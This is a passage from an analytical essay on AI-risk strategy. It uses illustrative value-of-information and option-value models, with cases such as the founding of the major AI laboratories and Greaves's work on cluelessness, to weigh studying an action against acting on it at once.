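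Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Anton Leicht calling campaigns to make AI a bigger political issue "a volatility-raising play", meaning that they widen the range of possible results. Someone who thinks the present course leads to disaster might welcome that, but someone who thinks it will probably turn out well should not. So even the choice between studying and campaigning depends partly on where the present course leads, a question that strategic study has not answered.

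### How study can do harm

Rozendal and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal has risks. Researchers who map possible catastrophes may give somebody the idea for one. They may also waste money and talent, which the three authors think is very likely for a number of projects. Researchers who overstate uncertainty may also make careful people hold back while careless ones take the lead. The consensus Flynn reported in 2017 may have had some of this effect, which would help explain why Scott Alexander could not find anyone with a plan in 2022.

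80,000 Hours gives an example from before the field existed. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted imminent worldwide famine. President Nixon set up a commission on population, many Indian states made sterilisation a condition for things like ration cards, water and medical care, and China introduced its one-child policy. The predicted famines did not come, and the measures did great harm. The book cannot have been the only cause, because India's national family-planning programme began in 1952. Still, the example is a warning about the claim that general advice is safe, since Ehrlich raised the alarm but governments chose the measures.

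Bostrom's *Superintelligence* fits the same pattern. It called for more strategic analysis, and Altman was recommending it shortly before he proposed OpenAI. Researchers could reduce this danger by sharing their work only with people they trust, as MIRI has mostly done since 2018. But outsiders cannot correct mistakes in research they never see, and Rozendal and colleagues gave the chance to correct mistakes as one of their main reasons for thinking study is safer than action.

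## How far the cases raise the value of further study

A study takes time and money even when it does no harm, so whether to do one depends on how much it is likely to improve the decision. Decision analysts call this improvement the value of information. *The Value of Information in War* credits the theory to Ronald Howard, who developed it at Stanford in 1966, and gives the example of somebody in a $500 suit on a day with a 10% chance of heavy rain. Going out without an umbrella means an expected loss of $50. If an umbrella costs $20, the best choice without a forecast is to buy one. With a perfect forecast, the person would buy one only when rain was coming, for an average cost of $2, so the forecast is worth $18. If umbrellas were free, the forecast would be worth nothing, because the person would take one anyway.

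The same reasoning can show how much the history of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic should raise the value of studying an action before taking it. The numbers in the model below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, but they show which unknowns matter most.

### The value of a perfect answer

Suppose an action has probability q of backfiring and raising the risk from AI, a loss of L. Otherwise it lowers the risk, a gain of V. If doing nothing is worth 0, acting is worth (1 − q)V − qL on average, and someone who cannot learn more should act if this is above zero.

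Suppose a study could tell them for certain whether the action would backfire. They should expect it to predict a backfire with probability q, because a perfect expert predicts an event as often as it happens, as the lecture notes *Value of Information* (van Dorp and Mazzuchi, 2006) explain. If the study predicts a backfire, they do nothing and get 0; otherwise they act and get V. Deciding after the study is therefore worth (1 − q)V on average.

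For someone who would have acted, the study adds qL, the expected loss they avoid. For someone who would have done nothing, it adds (1 − q)V, the expected gain they would have missed. People should act without a study only if (1 − q)V exceeds qL, so the value of a perfect answer is always the smaller of the two.

Suppose V and L are both 100. Before looking at any cases, someone might put q at 30%, which makes a perfect answer worth 30. The known cases change q to 27% if counted as a census of twelve early actions, 36% if the three laboratories count as one case, or 46% if the laboratories count as three independent cases. A perfect answer is then worth 27, 36 or 46. So the cases may raise the value of study by about half or lower it slightly.

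The value of further study peaks at 50, when q is 50%, and is back down to 30 when q is 70%. Beyond the peak, stronger evidence of backfire is a reason not to act. Somebody who thinks that founding another AI company has a 70% chance of backfiring has no more reason to study the idea than somebody who puts the chance at 30%, but does have a good reason to drop it.

The value of further study peaks at a lower chance of backfire (q) when the possible harm (L) is larger than the possible gain (V). The peak is at q = V/(V + L), so if L is 300 and V is 100, it is at 25%. All three estimates from the cases are above that, and the value of a perfect answer falls from 73 at 27% to 54 at 46%. With those stakes, such an action isn't worth taking unless a study clears it, and each further backfire makes it less likely that a study would.

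### Studies that fail and the cost of waiting

Real studies often find nothing, and people ignore some findings. Let r be the chance that a study discovers the action's true sign, meaning whether it helps or harms. If the study fails, the person does whatever they would have done without it. Let h be the chance that they heed a finding. The action may also achieve less if it is delayed for the study. Let d be the share of the stakes lost by waiting, so that both the possible gain and the possible loss shrink by the fraction d.

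While acting is the better default, the study helps only by stopping a harmful action, which it does with probability rh. That adds rhqL to the plan, and the delay then takes a share d of the total. Studying first is better than acting at once if

(1 − d)((1 − q)V − qL + rhqL) > (1 − q)V − qL,

which means that d must be below

rhqL / ((1 − q)V − qL + rhqL).

Strategic study has rarely settled the direction of an effect, so r is set at 0.2. With h at 0.5, the study has a 10% chance of preventing a harmful action. If q is 36%, acting at once is worth 28 and the study adds 3.6, so waiting is better when it loses less than 3.6/31.6, or about 11%, of the stakes.

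| How the known cases count | Chance of backfire | Value of acting at once | Value of a perfect answer | Largest acceptable loss from waiting, h = 0.5 | Same, h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census of twelve | 27% | 46 | 27 | 6% | 1% |
| Before looking at any | 30% | 40 | 30 | 7% | 1% |
| Three laboratories as one case | 36% | 28 | 36 | 11% | 3% |
| Three laboratories as three cases | 46% | 8 | 46 | 37% | 10% |

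The 37% limit in the last row is high because acting at once is worth only 8 at q = 46%, so there is little to lose by waiting. The limit is high even though the imperfect study adds only 4.6. It also depends heavily on V and L being equal. If V is 300 and L stays at 100, no limit for h = 0.5 is above 4%.

If an action's stakes shrink steadily to nothing over ten years, a limit of 11% allows a delay of about 14 months, and a limit of 6% allows about 7 months. If AI is moving so fast that the stakes disappear in three years, the delays are 4 months and 2 months. A movement with a permanent research field could avoid most of the delay by having the answer ready, but it would have to pay for the research. The formula also applies if study takes a share of the budget instead of time and the effects of acting shrink in proportion. The limit is then the largest share worth spending on study.

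Once q is high enough that doing nothing is the better default, delay matters much less. Study then helps only by showing that a good action is worth taking, and the value of this is (1 − d)rh(1 − q)V. A longer delay makes this value smaller but never negative, so study is always worth something if it costs nothing else. This assumes that the person would not act while waiting for the result.

The model assumes that researchers either find the truth or find nothing, which favors research. Suppose they also wrongly condemn a share m of good actions. At q = 36% and r = 0.2, following their advice does more harm than good once m is above about 11%, since good actions are more common than bad ones. People who knew how often such studies were wrong would ignore them and lose only the time spent on them, so the danger is that people trust the studies too much.

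### What the model implies for premises 3 to 5

Premise 5, that the cases are representative, affects the model through q. Raising q from 27% to 46% increases what the imperfect study adds from 2.7 to 4.6, less than doubling it. Premises 3 and 4, that ignorance was to blame and that research would have removed it, affect r and h, which have much wider plausible ranges. If incentives drove the decisions, so that h is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the study adds only a fifth as much. If nobody can find the answer, r is zero and so is the value of waiting for it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *Quasi-option value* makes the same point about environmental decisions, that there is nothing to gain from delay if further research cannot resolve the ignorance.

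People arguing for more study usually count each new backfire as support, but the same cases can also lower h. OpenAI's founders read a clear warning about their plan and went ahead. Suppose someone looks at the laboratories, raises q from 30% to 46%, and lowers h from 0.5 to 0.1 after concluding that founders rarely listen. The expected gain from further study then falls from 3.0 to 0.9. The acceptable delay still rises, from 7% to 10%, but only because acting now looks barely worthwhile.

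The value of h also depends on who is deciding. A donor who commissions a study of their own grant is likely to read it and can act on it without anyone else's agreement. With h at 0.9 and q at 36%, the acceptable loss from waiting is 19%, compared with 3% for a founder with h at 0.1. The model therefore supports studies that donors, advisers and job-seekers do for their own decisions much more than it supports research meant to restrain other people's laboratories.

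### Other people do not wait

V and L measure the difference the action makes compared with inaction, so inaction has a value of zero even if the world is changing. If companies are racing towards AGI, things may get worse whether or not a campaigner acts, and the harm that would happen either way cancels out of the comparison. But waiting can also change what the action would achieve, and the way the model handles this may overstate the value of delay.

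The limit assumes that waiting shrinks the gain and the harm equally. That is plausible for a warning like Bostrom's book. Once everyone has heard that AI is powerful, a new book will inspire fewer founders and inform fewer officials. But if the industry gets richer every year, a proposed law may become weaker and harder to pass while the backlash against it stays just as strong. If waiting shrinks only the gain, the limit becomes rhqL/((1 − q)V). With r = 0.2 and h = 0.5, that is about 4%, 6% and 9% for the three estimates from the cases, instead of 6%, 11% and 37%.

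The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy. Some people advise putting off expensive measures until the science improves, because society cannot recover the money. But the damage from warming grows in the meantime, and it may also be irreversible. A calculation that counts only one of these losses will be biased. Someone who delays an AI policy to avoid a lasting mistake should likewise count the lasting decisions that companies and governments will make during the delay.

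Delay can also lose everything at once. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, points out that a campaigner may miss the only moment when a policy could have passed. In the model, a 10% chance of missing that moment equals a certain loss of 10% of the stakes, which exceeds the limit at 27% or 30%.

If somebody else would have founded the laboratory anyway, the founder's decision makes less difference, good or bad. V and L shrink together, so the limit on delay stays the same, but a study of the decision is less valuable and may no longer be worth doing. If several people could each found the laboratory, the unilateralist's curse also applies, because preventing the laboratory requires all of them to heed the study.

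The model also assumes that the world does not react to what a person learns. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations*, a paper in game theory, drops that assumption because competitors may change their behaviour in response to an investigation. Free and accurate information never makes a sensible person worse off in ordinary decision analysis, but in a race it can make everyone worse off, as when two AI developers find out how close they are and both cut back on safety.

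### Actions that are hard to undo

Some mistakes do little harm because people can reverse them. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), makes the classic argument for extra caution about mistakes that people can't reverse. *Quasi-Option Value*, by Fisher and Hanemann (1985), restates the argument in one step.

Suppose planners can build on a piece of wild land now or later, and cannot restore it afterwards. Building now brings a benefit B in the first period. In the second period, the development either brings a gain V or, with probability q, turns out to have destroyed something valuable, a loss of L. The planners will know which by then, even if they wait. Building now is worth B + (1 − q)V − qL. Waiting gives up B but lets them build only if the development would bring V, so it is worth (1 − q)V. They should therefore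 build now only if B is larger than qL.

With B at 10, V and L at 100 and q at 36%, building now is worth 38 and waiting is worth 64. Planners who ignored what they would later learn would value waiting at only 28 and would build at once. The prospect of learning therefore adds 36 to the value of waiting, which economists call the quasi-option value. This value matters only because the development is irreversible. If the planners could tear the development down at no cost when the news was bad, building now would be worth 74, more than waiting.

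Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, turns this into a general rule. Acting now is justified only if it beats never acting by more than the combined value of being able to act later and learning in the meantime. In the example, building now beats never building by 38, but the option to build later is worth 28 and the learning is worth 36, so waiting is better. A plan can therefore have a positive expected value and still be worth postponing, which is easy to miss when the only choices considered are going ahead and giving up.

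This premium of 36 is the same quantity as the value of a perfect answer at q = 36%, so it should be counted only once. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that the premium is distinct from the value of information in the whole decision. In the example, the best plan is worth 64 with learning and 38 without it, so the information is worth only 26, because using it means giving up the first-period benefit of 10. The premium also needs the same discounts as the value of a study. If the planners had only a 10% chance of learning of the harm and acting on it, waiting would gain 3.6 but lose the benefit of 10, so they should build now.

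But irreversible acts do deserve more caution than the study model implies, because the information in Arrow and Fisher's argument arrives with time, even if nobody commissions research. Muehlhauser, in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, expected greater clarity to come partly from "just seeing how things play out in the world". If events alone have a further 30% chance of revealing whether an action helps or harms during the delay, on top of the 20% from study, then with h still at 0.5 and q at 36%, waiting adds 9 instead of 3.6, and the acceptable loss rises from 11% to 24%. Someone who has taken a reversible action learns from the same events and can stop if they show it is harmful.

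Arrow and Fisher's argument allows for some irreversible actions, because the benefit of acting may still be large enough after the premium is subtracted. The premium can also be modest in practice. The OECD cites a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly. For AI, the equivalent would be estimating how much harm a speed-up does, which would change V, L and q together.

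The argument also fails if people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where someone has to drill test wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. That strengthens the case for some development, though perhaps only a little, since a few wells may be enough. They think most environmental questions are different, because biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting it down. AI strategy has both kinds of question. Researchers can estimate how a grant would affect a laboratory's budget without making the grant, but they could not have found out how legislators would react to SB 1047 without introducing a bill.

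Reversibility is a matter of degree. MichaelA suggests asking how much of an action's effect would fade if people stopped pushing, and how much they could actively undo. For example, if campaigners make AI a bigger issue in politics and then regret it, other news may push it down the agenda again, or AI might have become a big issue without them. MichaelA also recommends trying a smaller version first to learn how large and lasting the effects would be.

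If people could recover 90% of the loss from a backfire by stopping, L would effectively be 10. At q = 36%, acting would then be worth about 60, and a study with r = 0.2 and h = 0.5 would add only 0.36. Waiting for the study would be worthwhile only if the delay lost less than 0.6% of the stakes, which is about three weeks on the ten-year schedule. A reading group, a small workshop or a trial fellowship probably needs no strategic study beforehand, as long as somebody watches the results and is willing to stop it.

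Laws are harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* argues that governments rarely repeal regulations, so they should value the chance to wait and learn before adding one. But Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Founding a leading AI company is much closer to irreversible. Its founders can resign, but its staff, investors and published methods remain, as do the rivals it has provoked.

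### One decision or the whole situation

Researchers can study whether one particular action will help, or a broader question that affects many actions, such as whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk. The model gives a rough way to compare the two. At q = 36% and h = 0.5, a narrow study with a 20% chance of settling one decision adds 3.6. A broad study with a 2% chance of settling its question adds 0.36 to each decision it affects, so it is worth more than the narrow study if it affects more than ten decisions of the same size.

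This helps explain why Rozendal and colleagues favour strategic questions and why Daniel, their critic, preferred modest fact-finding. Both could accept the arithmetic and disagree about that 2%. If the true figure is 0.2%, a broad study has to affect more than a hundred decisions. Researchers can start broad studies years before a decision comes up, so the studies cause little delay, but a mistake in one spreads to everyone who relies on it.

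*A personal take on longtermist AI governance* suggests that newcomers can work on narrow questions that more experienced people have picked as likely to change a decision, even if the newcomers do not know exactly why. This provides some of the benefit of a wide view without everyone having to acquire one. It depends on the experienced people choosing well, which is uncertain given how little they agreed about their goals.

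The model counts only the value of accepting or rejecting an action that somebody has already thought of. Broad study can also suggest new actions or improve old ones, a large benefit that the model leaves out. This would be valuable even if q were zero. The laboratory cases provide little evidence about how often it happens, so they give no reason to raise or lower this part of the value of study.

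### Whether anyone can set these probabilities

All these calculations need a value for q, and some philosophers doubt that there is a right one. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, separates two kinds of ignorance about an action's distant effects. In one kind, a bad outcome is as likely if we don't act as if we do. For example, helping an old lady across the road changes the timing of other people's days and eventually which children are born. One of their descendants might be a murderous dictator, but not helping is just as likely to lead to one. Greaves argues that people can treat such possibilities as cancelling out and ignore them.

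She thinks other cases are harder. People may have specific reasons to expect an action's indirect effects to be good, other specific reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh the two. She calls this complex cluelessness. Her main example is giving bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments that a larger population would be better and that it would be worse. These arguments differ in kind and do not cancel out as the possible dictators do. The dispute over speeding up AI has the same structure, because speeding up would leave less time for safety research but bring earlier experience with weak systems.

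One response Greaves explores is that a rational person in this position should hold a set of probabilities at once. Suppose the evidence allows any value of q from 27% to 60%, and V and L are both 100. Acting is then worth anything from 46 to −20, so some of the permitted probabilities favour acting and others favour doing nothing. She considers several rules for such cases, including a permissive rule under which either choice is acceptable and a strict one under which neither is. Under the rule she finds most promising as an account of why these choices feel so uncomfortable, there is no fact of the matter about which choice is permissible.

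Study is still worthwhile if nothing is lost by doing it, because a perfect answer is worth at least 27 for every value of q in that range. If studying means losing something, the better choice can depend on q. With r = 0.2, h = 0.5 and a delay that loses 10% of the stakes, studying first is worse than acting at once if q is 27% but better if q is 46%. Somebody who is clueless about whether to act may therefore be clueless about whether to study first.

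Greaves allows that the orthodox reply to this picture, on which each person settles on a probability and acts on it, may be correct. She also observes that everyday choices, such as which degree to take or whether to have children, have the same structure, and most people make them without paralysis. Someone who takes the orthodox view can use the model as it stands with their own value of q, and others can still use it to check whether a decision would change anywhere in the range of values they take seriously.
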